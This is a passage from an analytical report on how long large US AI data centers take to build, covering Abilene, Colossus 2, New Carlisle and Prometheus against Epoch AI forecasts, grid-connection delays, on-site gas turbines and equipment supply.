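| 1–4 | May 23, 2026 | 722 | 412 MW | 600 MW | Estimate, one month after a post by Oracle |
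| 1–6 | September 10, 2026 | 832 | 618 MW | 900 MW | Oracle earnings call |
| 1–8 | November 1, 2026 | 884 | 824 MW | 1,200 MW | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

The September 26 date is for all of Building 1. Some chips probably ran earlier, because Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, so the lead time is between 13 and 16 months.

Crusoe's first two buildings took longer than the 12 months given in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. That count starts with vertical construction in September 2024, which had thousands of people working around the clock, and ends with the announcement that the buildings were operational. It leaves out at least three months of site preparation before the first steel went up. It also takes the announcement to cover both buildings, but Epoch AI's satellite image from that week shows trucks and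 construction equipment still around Building 2, and Epoch AI dates that building's full operation to late December.

The site had had a 200 MW substation since 2022, which its owner expanded in 2024, so the first building didn't have to wait for a new grid connection. Epoch AI judged the substation large enough for the first two buildings, but that is hard to reconcile with its own estimate that they need about 300 MW at peak. Ten gas turbines on the site may have covered the difference. The 1 GW substation for the rest of the campus was still not quite finished in January 2026.

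In April 2026, Epoch AI overestimated how much of Abilene was running. Its April 17 report gave 0.6 GW of facility power because it counted four buildings as operational. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was running, which meant two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction to about 300 MW of facility power, and a delay for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from above since late March, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, which in hindsight was a better sign of whether they were running.

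After its first building started running, Abilene added an average of 1.8 MW of IT power a day until November 2026. Colossus 2 added about 3 MW a day over its fastest eight months. Abilene's November total is less certain than its September one because Oracle confirmed 618 MW on its September call but gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimated their dates by comparing Building 8 in March 2026 with Building 3 at a similar stage.

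OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW and directed the extra capacity to other locations. Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to take the adjacent 900 MW site. Epoch AI's June 2026 data list it as a Microsoft project, with the first half due in September 2027 and the rest in November. Construction went ahead with a different tenant, so an authority tracking large sites would still have had 2.1 GW to follow in Abilene.

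### When a site reaches one gigawatt

Whether a site has reached one gigawatt of facility power depends on its overhead. To estimate facility power, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others. The table below applies both factors to Epoch AI's late-November estimates of IT power. The last column shows the factor each site would need to reach one gigawatt.

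| Site | IT power | Facility power at 1.2 | Facility power at 1.4 | Factor needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,495 MW | 1,744 MW | Already above |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | 1,452 MW | Already above |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 989 MW | 1,154 MW | 1.21 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | 811 MW | 946 MW | 1.48 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 763 MW | 890 MW | 1.57 |

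Abilene passes one gigawatt with almost any plausible factor. Its factor is raised by hot Texas summers and a closed cooling loop, which saves water but uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. Epoch AI's figure of 1.2 GW implies a factor of about 1.46. Prometheus would need a slightly higher factor to reach one gigawatt, and it is in a cooler state, so it probably falls short. Its 676 MW was also a projection for November 30, based partly on the expected opening of two gas plants.

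### Checking Epoch AI's forecasts for 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large US sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI counted from the first visible land clearing or construction to the earliest date on which the whole campus could draw one gigawatt. In a newsletter headline the same month, Epoch AI (2025) put it more strongly, saying build times "can be 2 years or less".

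Much of the range rested on projections. The one-year figure was xAI's own target for Colossus 2, and Epoch AI expected five sites to cross the threshold during 2026. All five can now be checked.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later evidence | Time from land clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Between February 9 and March 23, 2026 | 24 to 25.5 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April 6 and June 15, 2026 | 13 to 15.5 months |
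| Fairwater Atlanta (Fayetteville, Georgia) | March 2026, "borderline" | Probably not reached by late November 2026 | Not yet known |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Probably not reached by late November 2026 | 57 to 63 months on current projections |
| Abilene | July 2026 | Between September 10 and November 1, 2026, estimated | 27 to 29 months |

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 910 MW of IT power for 686,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's separate record of computing capacity shows the site reaching that level on March 23, 2026. If facility power is 1.2 times IT power, 910 MW of IT power corresponds to about 1.09 GW of facility power. The previous capacity level, still in place on February 9, 2026, would fall short of a gigawatt even at a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI dates land clearing at New Carlisle to February 9, 2024, and the first seven buildings to June 2025, about 16 months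 later.

All five forecasts were too early. The three sites that reached a gigawatt did so between about one week and three and a half months after the end of the forecast month. These misses aren't large, given that Epoch AI allows for errors of three months either way in its dates for the largest sites. But if the errors were random, some sites would have been ahead of schedule.

The other two missed by much more. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gave an estimate of 636 MW of IT power in July 2026 and the same in late November. Epoch AI had earlier noticed two more shells on the campus but did not know whether Microsoft would be the tenant. If another company takes them, Microsoft's part may stay below a gigawatt for some time.

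Prometheus had 368 MW of IT power in May, the month in which Epoch AI had forecast it would reach a gigawatt. Part of the gap arose because Epoch AI removed five data centers and a tent building from the project in April, after an industry expert told it that they weren't the AI facilities it had assumed, but the rest was a real shortfall. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects 740 MW of IT power for January 2027 and 868 MW for July 2027, so the site should pass one gigawatt of facility power between those dates, depending on the overhead factor.

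Land clearing at Prometheus began in April 2022, so if the site reaches one gigawatt in 2027, it will have taken 4.75 to 5.25 years, well above the range of 1 to 3.6 years. But Meta didn't build continuously over that period, and crews began clearing a new area for the northern tents only in June 2025. Counting from the first land clearing therefore overstates how long the newest parts take to build.

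Of the three completed cases, only Colossus 2 took less than two years, so the newsletter's headline describes the fastest builder better than the usual one. New Carlisle took just over two years, and Abilene took almost two and a half. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author at the AI Futures Project, also allows about two years for a new gigawatt site, plus time to fix problems with each new generation of chips.

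A site can matter to an authority long before it reaches a gigawatt. Abilene passed 100 MW of IT power after 16 months, about a year before the estimated date for reaching a gigawatt. New Carlisle had around 300,000 H100-equivalents at 16 months, which made it the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's records at the time.

### Do larger projects take longer?

If larger sites took longer to build, the largest future sites would give more warning than today's. Epoch AI made a similar argument when Colossus 1 was still the largest AI supercomputer it knew of. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing investment adds about a year of lead time. This lead time runs from planning a new AI model to deploying it, so it covers more than construction.

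The argument has two steps. First, investors can't be sure that a much larger computing budget will pay off, so they spend in stages and check the revenue from each stage before paying for the next. Second, each larger stage depends on something that takes longer to get. A small developer can rent chips within days, but a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars would need new chip factories.

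| Main constraint | Computing investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Constructing a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Constructing a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
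| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment grows ten thousandfold and lead time grows by 4 to 5 years, or a little over a year for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI illustrated the effect with OpenAI, which it thought had more than $15 billion worth of computing capacity, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The extra lead times move that date to about 2035, because the delay at each stage pushes back all later stages.

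Epoch AI acknowledged that its estimate is uncertain. Investors might learn to judge returns before deployment, for example from better benchmarks. Builders might match the speed of Colossus 1 or start on permits before funding is in place. Epoch AI also thought the true increase could be only four months for each tenfold step. The same passage gives eight months as the main estimate, but Epoch AI uses a year elsewhere, so the one-year figure is only approximate.

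xAI built both Colossus sites with similar methods, so they offer a small test of the prediction. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents after 131 days, at a cost of about $5.3 billion. Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 after 472 days, at about $35.8 billion. The elevenfold increase in computing capacity took 341 extra days, close to the predicted year. Two sites can't establish a rule, and Epoch AI's figure also covers planning and model development, but size still affected build time under xAI's methods.

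But build times can differ just as much between builders. Abilene cost an estimated $31.2 billion and took almost two and a half years, within the 2 to 3 years in Epoch AI's table. Colossus 2 cost slightly more but was finished more than a year faster. SynMax found that large campuses went up at least as fast as smaller ones, which is also evidence against a strong effect of size, though its sample predates the first gigawatt site.

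Growth in the largest sites hasn't slowed so far. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months from August 2024, when Colossus 1 started up. Part of that growth comes from better chips, and the record for IT power doubled more slowly, about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On the seven-month trend, the largest site in late November 2026 should have had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 had an estimated 1,475,000.

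The trend is uncertain. It rests on ten record-setting points, and annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold when Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors. Epoch AI also later cut its estimate for the last point, Prometheus in May 2026, from 760,000 H100-equivalents to 419,000. New Carlisle already had about 690,000 by then, so the correction lowers the record only slightly.

Growth could stay fast while individual projects took longer because the companies started new sites before finishing earlier ones. Crews were clearing land at Prometheus, New Carlisle and Abilene before Colossus 1 had run any chips. This weakens the first step of Epoch AI's argument, in which investors wait for results. But the companies still committed in stages. The first land clearing at Abilene was for only two of the eight buildings.

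Growth in the size of the largest data centers may slow. In June 2026, Epoch AI predicted that no data center would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 is still growing and should reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by late February 2027, which would keep it near the trend until then. The next three sites in the forecast were Google's Goodnight site, with 2 million in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028. Staying on trend would require almost 4 million by October 2027, about twice the capacity expected at Goodnight.

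Longer lead times could explain that gap. Hyperion first appears in Epoch AI's data in December 2024, three years before its projected opening. Epoch AI had earlier cited Hyperion as a project that would take four to five years and finish in late 2029 or 2030. The projected date has since moved earlier, whereas large construction projects usually run late. Epoch AI expects growth to return to trend with Cedar Rapids and Hyperion, although Hyperion's 3.7 million would still be about 30 percent below the middle of the trend.

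Larger sites seem to take longer to build, but an authority shouldn't count on a full extra year for every tenfold increase in size. The effect of size is hard to separate from differences in builders, sites and power supply, and the evidence only covers sites up to a little over one gigawatt.

### Delayed and cancelled projects

The claim that half of planned US data center projects had been delayed or cancelled by April 2026 is unverified. It also combines delays, which give an authority more time, with cancellations, which remove the site.

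Two better-documented figures come close to the claim but measure other things, and neither supports the conclusion that half of the planned capacity has disappeared. SynMax's April count implies that about two-thirds of the US projects with an announced 2026 opening wouldn't open that year, but it doesn't separate late projects from those that nobody ever meant to build. JLL found that 57 percent of projects ran at least three months late in 2025, a figure that covers only delays.

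All seven US Stargate sites had some active development in April 2026, but Abilene's last buildings were late and OpenAI gave up the expansion there. That expansion would count as a cancellation if projects were tracked by tenant, but not if they were tracked by site.

### What holds projects up

Power was the clearest cause of delay at Prometheus. In August 2026, twelve tent buildings in the northern part of the site looked finished but had no electricity, because the gas plants meant to supply them weren't running. Epoch AI expects the last six to wait almost two more years, until July 2028, when their power plant should be ready.

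Large transformers and turbines are slow to arrive partly because their manufacturers are cautious about expanding. Patel and his co-author note that turbine makers nearly went bankrupt after expanding in the early 2000s for a surge in electricity demand that then collapsed. New factories also need decades of orders to pay off. Patel and his co-author think data center companies could overcome this reluctance by paying more. Power generation is only about 7 percent of a data center's cost, so paying twice as much for it might be worthwhile if it brought the site into use sooner.

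Chips make up 60 to 70 percent of the investment, so every month they wait for a building or electricity is expensive. Chips can also delay the use of a finished building. Epoch AI allows about three months for Oracle to fill Abilene's first building after the first racks arrived. Total chip supply is another limit, since the seven US Stargate sites would need the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, roughly all the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

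Labor may be harder to expand than equipment. The Abilene site employed more than 5,000 people to build 1.2 GW of capacity. Patel and his co-author calculate that 100 GW would take about 417,000 workers at the same ratio. The United States has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, and they expect higher pay to draw in enough people over the next few years.

Financing doesn't yet seem to be the main obstacle. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded in August 2026 that it was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. But in June 2026, his colleague Isabel Juniewicz found that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. Companies in that position have to borrow or raise money from investors to keep building at the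 same pace. This especially matters for Stargate because Oracle is to own the computers at five of the seven US sites.

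## Generating power on site instead of waiting for the grid

On-site generation let both Colossus sites run before their grid connections were finished. But it requires generators, a fuel supply and permission to operate, and any of these can take longer to get than the building takes to construct. xAI avoided most of the wait for generators by buying or leasing mobile ones. A company that orders new turbines today usually has to wait for the manufacturer to build them.

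### Why a grid connection takes years

To connect a data center to the grid, a developer first tells the utility how much power it wants and where. Engineers then model the network with the new load added, including on the hottest days and with a line or power station out of service, to see what would overload. The utility needs these results to know which lines, transformers and substations it has to add. It then has to settle who pays, get land and approvals for the lines, order the equipment and build. Many of these steps can't overlap. For example, the utility can't order equipment before it knows what it needs.

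Each study also depends on other customers' plans. Two data centers in the same area may together need a new line that neither would need alone, so if one withdraws, the utility may have to redo the other's study. Duplicate requests for the same project make these repeat studies more common. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT had about 226 GW of large customers waiting in November 2025, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a report by the tracking firm Cleanview. The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing data center agreements in March 2023 to study about 30 GW of expected demand, and resumed in July 2025.

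TechRadar's *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines* attributes the seven-year figure for 100 MW in Northern Virginia to the International Energy Agency. Thomas gives seven years as the upper end for the area, so the figure is better read as a bad case in a crowded market than as a national norm.

### What on-site generation takes off the critical path

Suppose a building takes 18 months and a grid connection takes 48. If the developer starts both on the same day, the site opens after 48 months. If the developer also orders turbines that day, and they take 12 months to arrive and 3 to install, the power is ready after 15 months. The site can then open when the building is finished, 30 months earlier than with grid power. If the turbines take 30 months to arrive, the finished building has to wait for power and the site opens after 33 months, which still saves 15 months.

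Many developers plan to generate their own power first and connect to the grid later. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, is to run for its first five years on 366 MW of its own gas generation, which may later connect to the local grid. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia, that has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the utility wouldn't be able to connect it for many years. Once a data center is connected to the grid, its generators can replace the diesel units that most data centers keep for emergencies.

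On-site generation also requires an air permit and, unless the site is near a large gas main, a new pipeline. New Mexico blocked a pipeline meant to supply the Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, and Thomas now expects the site to miss its 2027 opening date.

### The equipment

Engineers describe a generator's fuel use by its heat rate, the heat it needs to make one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour contains 3,412 British thermal units (Btu), so a machine with a heat rate of 9,630 Btu is about 35 percent efficient.

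Turbines mounted on trailers are the fastest machines to install. GE Vernova's TM2500, an aeroderivative turbine, produces 37 MW at the US grid frequency and is 36.6 percent efficient, according to GE's *TM2500* (2021). It can run on gas or liquid fuel, and xAI has used dozens of them. GE Vernova's *Gas turbines* gives 11 days for installation and testing, another GE Vernova brochure gives less than three weeks once the unit is on the ground, and GE Vernova (2025) offers power within as little as 30 days of signing a contract. Thirty days is possible only if a unit is available and the site already has fuel and foundations.

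Permanent aeroderivative turbines take longer to install but use less fuel. The 35 MW LM2500XPRESS arrives 95 percent assembled, according to NS Energy's *Crusoe Scales AI Data Centres with 29 Aeroderivative Turbines*. Its heat rates in GE Vernova's *Proven flexibility, technology and performance* imply an efficiency of about 39 percent. The larger LM6000 produces roughly 45 to 57 MW, depending on the version, and GE Vernova expects installation and testing to take 90 days. The 16.5 MW industrial turbine in Solar Turbines' *Titan 130* is about 35 percent efficient. It is not a converted aircraft engine, but it competes for the same projects.

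Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders to push pistons, as a car engine does. They are small, so large sites need hundreds. Plans call for 813 engines of 450 kilowatts each at El Paso and 620 at the Stargate site in Shackelford County, most of them about ten times as powerful. Caterpillar's engines can go from idle to full output in about seven seconds. Thomas notes that nobody has yet run Caterpillar's engines in the numbers planned for the largest projects, which makes those projects riskier.

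Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than turbines, which helps where residents oppose a gas plant. Supply is the main limit. Bloom Energy, the leading maker, could produce 1 GW of fuel cells a year in mid-2026 and planned to reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Thomas counted 3.9 GW of Bloom equipment in data center projects. Making that much would take almost two years even at the higher rate.

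Utilities usually buy much larger turbines, often around 400 MW each, and install them in combined-cycle plants. These plants use the turbine's hot exhaust to make steam that drives a second turbine, producing more electricity from the same gas. But such a plant can take up to 80 months to start operating, according to *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026), a summary of research by the energy data firm Enverus. Only one project in Thomas's survey plans to use large turbines on site.

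Delivery times for smaller machines are shorter but vary. Haubert says engines, small and medium turbines, and fuel cells take 18 to 24 months from start to operation. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute says smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months to deliver, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). The table combines these figures. Its efficiencies for engines, fuel cells and combined-cycle plants are typical industry values, not measurements of a particular model.

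| Equipment | Unit size | Wait | Installation | Efficiency | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted turbine | 35–37 MW | As little as 30 days if a unit is available | 11 days to 3 weeks | 35–37% | Gas or liquid fuel |
| Permanent small turbine | 16.5–57 MW | 18–36 months for delivery | About 90 days for a 50 MW unit | 35–41% | Gas, some also liquid fuel |
| Reciprocating engine | 0.45–4.5 MW | 18–24 months to operation | Weeks for some mobile units | 40–45% | Gas |
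| Fuel cell | Under 1 MW per module | 18–24 months to operation | Included in the wait | 50–60% | Gas |
| Large combined-cycle plant | About 400 MW per turbine | Over 5 years for delivery | 1–2 years | About 60% | Gas |

Most large gas-powered sites also have batteries, because the chips' demand can change faster than a generator can follow. The TM2500 generator changes its output by 20 MW a minute, so going from zero to full load takes almost two minutes, while a battery responds in milliseconds. Meta's planned site in Bowling Green, Ohio, pairs a 350 MW gas plant with 176 Tesla battery containers, each of which can supply about 1.9 MW for two hours.

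### How many units a site needs

A site with 300 MW of facility power, about the size of Colossus 2 when its first cluster started, would need 19 of the smallest turbines (16.5 MW each), nine 35 MW units or six 50 MW units. Data centers usually add one or two spares so that they can keep running when a machine fails or needs maintenance. The table includes two spares.

| Unit size | Units for 300 MW | With two spares | Units for 1 GW | With two spares | Daily gas use at 300 MW | Daily gas use at 1 GW |
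|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 MW | 19 | 21 | 61 | 63 | 74 million cubic feet | 246 million cubic feet |
| 35 MW (trailer) | 9 | 11 | 29 | 31 | 71 million cubic feet | 238 million cubic feet |
| 50 MW | 6 | 8 | 20 | 22 | 65 million cubic feet | 218 million cubic feet |

The gas figures come from the turbines' heat rates. At 9,630 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the 16.5 MW turbines need about 2.9 billion Btu an hour to produce 300 MW. A cubic foot of gas supplies about 940 Btu of usable heat, the value in Solar Turbines' *Titan 130* (2009), so the site burns about 3.1 million cubic feet an hour. The spares add little to this because the site needs the same total output. The 35 MW and 50 MW rows use heat rates of 9,333 Btu for the trailer-mounted TM2500 and 8,533 Btu for one version of the LM6000.

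These figures are for full load. At the usual average of 60 to 80 percent of that load, a 1 GW site might burn 130 to 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, but the pipeline still has to be able to supply the maximum.

Two spares may be too few for a large site. GE Vernova says the LM6000 is available 98 percent of the time. If each 50 MW unit matches that figure and failures are independent, the 300 MW site would be short of full power for about 4 hours a year. The 1 GW site would be short for about 80 hours, because it has 22 machines that can fail and only two spares. A third spare would cut that to about 9 hours. Spares would not help if a blocked pipeline or a fault in shared switchgear stopped many units at once.

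Hot weather also reduces turbine output. Manufacturers rate turbines at 15°C, and GE lists only 32 MW for the TM2500 at 30°C. At that output, all 31 trailer-mounted units in the table, including both spares, would produce 992 MW, just short of a gigawatt. A site in Texas or Tennessee would need several more units.

Besides the wait, developers avoid large turbines because backing them up requires more spare capacity. Three 400 MW turbines can supply 1 GW, but covering the failure of one takes a fourth, which brings installed capacity to 1.6 GW. Haubert puts the ratio of installed capacity to power supplied at about 1.5 for large plants and as little as 1.1 for engines and fuel cells.

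How much backup a site needs also depends on what its computers do. If power fails during training, the operator can resume from the last saved copy of the model, but customers using a finished model would lose their service. Thomas suggests this is one reason so many of the largest on-site power projects are for companies that train models.

### Why companies accept the cost

Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. He checks this against Microsoft's September 2025 contract with the cloud company Nebius, worth $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing capacity in Vineland, New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt a year. That figure comes from only one contract and is revenue, not profit.

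If the estimate applies to IT power, a site with 300 MW of facility power and 200 to 250 MW of IT power would earn $2 billion to $3 billion a year. Noble put average turbine prices at about $3,000 per kilowatt in March 2026, up from $2,000 six months earlier. At the higher price, the eight 50 MW units in the example would cost $1.2 billion, or five to seven months of revenue. A developer that expects to wait two more years for a grid connection could therefore earn back the price of the generators well before the site was connected.

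Fuel efficiency matters much less than delivery time. At an assumed gas price of $4 per million Btu, a year of fuel for the 300 MW site at full load would cost a little over $100 million with the 16.5 MW turbines. The more efficient 50 MW units would cut that by about $12 million, which the site earns in around two days, so a developer would accept the less efficient machine if it arrived a week sooner.

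The calculation assumes that power is the only thing missing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his company risked having chips in storage because it lacked finished buildings to plug them into. Generators add no revenue if the chips or the building are ready later than the grid connection would have been. Waiting for the grid also delays part of the revenue rather than eliminating it, although chips lose value as they wait.

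A plan to generate power on site can fail if the plant can't get its permits. Seven of the nine deliveries of computing capacity in the Vineland contract depend on an on-site gas plant, and Nebius has had trouble getting the plant's air permit.

### How much on-site generation exists

By mid-2026, plans for on-site power were common, but few plants were operating. Thomas counted 59 US data centers with about 90 GW of planned on-site generation, equal to more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. Developers announced 92 percent of that generation in 2025 or later.

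| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Generating capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 37% |
| Power plant under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

xAI's two Colossus sites accounted for 1,498 MW of the operating capacity, or three quarters. Stargate Abilene had 360 MW and Vantage's Virginia site 132 MW. Even this may overstate how many companies depend on the method. Cadena 3's *Crusoe abandona un plan de $1.25B para usar turbinas Boom*, which draws on a TechCrunch article, reports that Abilene now runs on grid power and keeps its turbines only as backup. Without Abilene, xAI's share rises to 92 percent. Thomas describes Abilene's turbines as a way to start training before the full grid connection was ready, so they may have begun as bridge power and become backup later.

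In March 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF published a higher total of about 114 GW planned across 115 projects, with 2 GW operating, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). That count is worldwide, but almost 90 percent of the projects are in the United States, so geography explains only part of the gap. BloombergNEF lists about 100 US projects to Thomas's 59, which suggests that it includes more early proposals or splits large projects into several entries.

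The two firms' figures differ even more for generation under construction, with 7.5 GW from BloombergNEF and 1.1 GW in Thomas's status table. BloombergNEF may have included all generation at sites where work on the data center has begun, even if work on the power plant hasn't. Thomas elsewhere puts that total at 7.8 GW. The 1.1 GW figure is more useful for judging when the electricity will arrive.

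Enverus forecasts that on-site generation will serve 22.5 GW of new US data center demand from 2026 to 2030, or 36 percent of the capacity added in that period. This figure measures demand, while the other two totals measure generating capacity, which includes spares. Enverus expects all industrial sites to need 31.6 GW of generation for 25.5 GW of demand. At the same ratio, data centers would need about 28 GW, slightly less than a third of what Thomas found in developers' plans. Some of the remaining planned capacity could still be built after 2030, since one Utah project plans its last stage for 2032.

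Thomas also expects less on-site capacity than companies have planned. He forecast that 2.8 to 3.2 GW would be operating by the end of 2026, and 5 to 13 GW a year later. Reaching 13 GW would require every project with a signed tenant to finish on time. His 2026 forecast included 400 MW from gas plants at Meta's Prometheus site by the third quarter, but those plants still weren't running in August.

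### Can other companies get the turbines?

Gas turbine manufacturers have sold much of their production for the rest of the decade. In July 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that by late October, the company expected to have at least 130 GW under contract at the end of the year. An executive at Mitsubishi Power, another of the largest manufacturers, has warned that much new generating capacity may not be available until 2031.

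The 2031 date applies mainly to large turbines, which few data centers plan to use. But the shortage is spreading to smaller ones as buyers switch. Customers ordered 846 gas turbines worldwide in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, but the capacity ordered rose by only 72 percent, so the average size of the turbines ordered fell from about 146 MW to 119 MW. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a turbine at almost five years in 2025, up from two in 2021, though it expects waits to start falling by 2027 as new factories open.

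Recent orders suggest that a well-funded developer can still get equipment in one to two years. Crusoe ordered 13 converted jet engines in April 2026 for delivery by summer 2027, according to the supplier, PROENERGY (2026). Caterpillar is due to deliver 2 GW of engines to a West Virginia site between 8 and 19 months after the order. An ordinary building takes close to the same time to construct, so a developer that orders early enough can keep power from delaying the opening. But it can't match the 122 days Colossus 1 took unless it finds machines that are already available.

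One way to avoid relying on the factories is to use converted jet engines. PROENERGY overhauls retired engines of the type used on Boeing 747s and attaches a generator to each, producing up to 50 MW per engine. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reports that xAI has put eight at its Mississippi power plant. With Crusoe's 13, that makes 21 units and 1,050 MW, which matches the capacity Thomas lists for PROENERGY but is only 4 percent of the equipment he could identify.

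In theory there are many more engines to convert. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that the engines of retired military aircraft in Arizona could supply up to 40 GW. But these engines have been out of use for more than a decade on average, and nobody knows how many are in good enough condition to convert. The Air Force might also want to keep some of them.

In December 2025, Crusoe agreed to pay $1.25 billion for 29 turbines of 42 MW each from Boom Supersonic, a developer of passenger jets that had never sold a turbine. Crusoe's executives had told Boom's chief executive that they had "bought all the turbines we can get" and still had chips without power. At the time of the deal, Boom hadn't yet tested the core of the engine on which the turbine is based.

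The deal between Boom and Crusoe ended in September 2026. Boom's chief executive, Blake Scholl, said that turbines were no longer part of Crusoe's main power supply in the near term. That is hard to reconcile with Crusoe's plan to run its 900 MW Microsoft site in Abilene on gas turbines. Crusoe told TechCrunch it would keep using turbines, "just not Boom's", as quoted in New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). The withdrawal is therefore better evidence about Boom than about demand for on-site power.

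Boom ran the engine core for the first time on November 21, 2026. It plans to test a complete engine around the middle of 2027, when it has also promised the first deliveries, so any problem in testing would probably delay those deliveries. Scholl says other buyers will get about 250 MW in 2027, the output of six turbines. Boom aims to make 25 turbines a year by 2028, which would add about 1 GW a year. That would help a few large sites but is small compared with GE Vernova's backlog.

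A site with its own generators still needs a tenant. Fermi America, a Texas developer, bought secondhand turbines from an industrial plant and six unused ones meant for another project, with a combined capacity of over 600 MW. It still had no tenant in mid-2026, and Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable construction for months.

Tenants may also distrust the power plan. In Wyoming, Crusoe proposed a campus powered by fuel cells and gas turbines. Oracle doubted the power arrangements and Google questioned the cost and schedule, according to 杨's *Google疑虑致Crusoe被迫退出，怀俄明州AI数据中心项目并未终止*, which cites Bloomberg. 杨 reports that Crusoe came under pressure to leave the project. The local utility is continuing without Crusoe and expects the site to open in early 2028.

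### Google's fast builds without on-site gas

Google plans to shorten the wait in Texas without building a gas plant by putting an 850 MW data center next to a wind and solar project owned by the power company AES. The project already has a grid agreement, and a recent rule change lets a data center on the same site share it. Cleanview's *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas* estimates that this will take 18 months instead of more than five years. According to Thomas in *Google's Data Center Power Strategy in the Era of AI*, with a similar project by the developer Intersect Power, Google expects to open nearly 2 GW of data centers in 2027 and 2028 without joining the Texas queue.

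The 18 months is a planned figure, and the wind farm isn't due until August 2027. Google can avoid the wait for a grid connection because AES already spent years getting one. Other developers can copy the method only where they find a power project with a suitable connection and enough land beside it.

Cleanview also describes the site as running "almost entirely" on the wind and solar next to it, which is doubtful. The project would have 600 MW of solar and 945 MW of wind. If the solar panels average 25 percent of their maximum output and the wind turbines 40 percent, both reasonable for West Texas, they would produce about 530 MW on average. That is 62 percent of the data center's full load, and on still nights the data center would depend mostly on the grid.

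Google hasn't given up on-site gas either. Crusoe has applied to build a 933 MW gas plant with no grid connection at Google's Goodnight campus in North Texas. Axios' *Google eyes natural gas as AI power demand outpaces clean energy* (2026) describes the campus as largely gas-powered, but according to Thomas's documents, the plant would power only two of the campus's buildings. Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* reports that in February 2026, two other buildings were already up and the site had no turbines. Google confirmed that it was working with Crusoe on the campus but said it hadn't signed a contract to buy power from the plant.

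## Reused buildings, prefabricated modules and tents

A company with its own generators doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, so constructing the building often becomes the next source of delay. Developers shorten this work mainly by moving into existing buildings, buying factory-assembled power and cooling equipment, or putting the computers in light structures such as tents.

*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, divides the construction of a 50 MW data center into four stages. Groundworks, which include leveling the site and pouring foundations, take 4 to 6 months, and the shell takes 2.5 to 4.5 months. Fit-out, the installation of the electrical and cooling systems, takes 7 to 11 months, and testing takes 3 to 8 months. Construction usually takes 18 to 24 months in total, and permits take 12 to 13 months before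 that.

On these figures, groundworks and shell together take 6.5 to 10.5 months, so reusing a building saves less time than Lovely's estimate of 18 to 24 months for a shell suggests. xAI therefore probably saved less than a year by putting Colossus 1 in the Electrolux factory, although such a large building might take longer to build than a 50 MW one.

| Method | Steps that disappear | Steps that run in parallel | Steps that remain |
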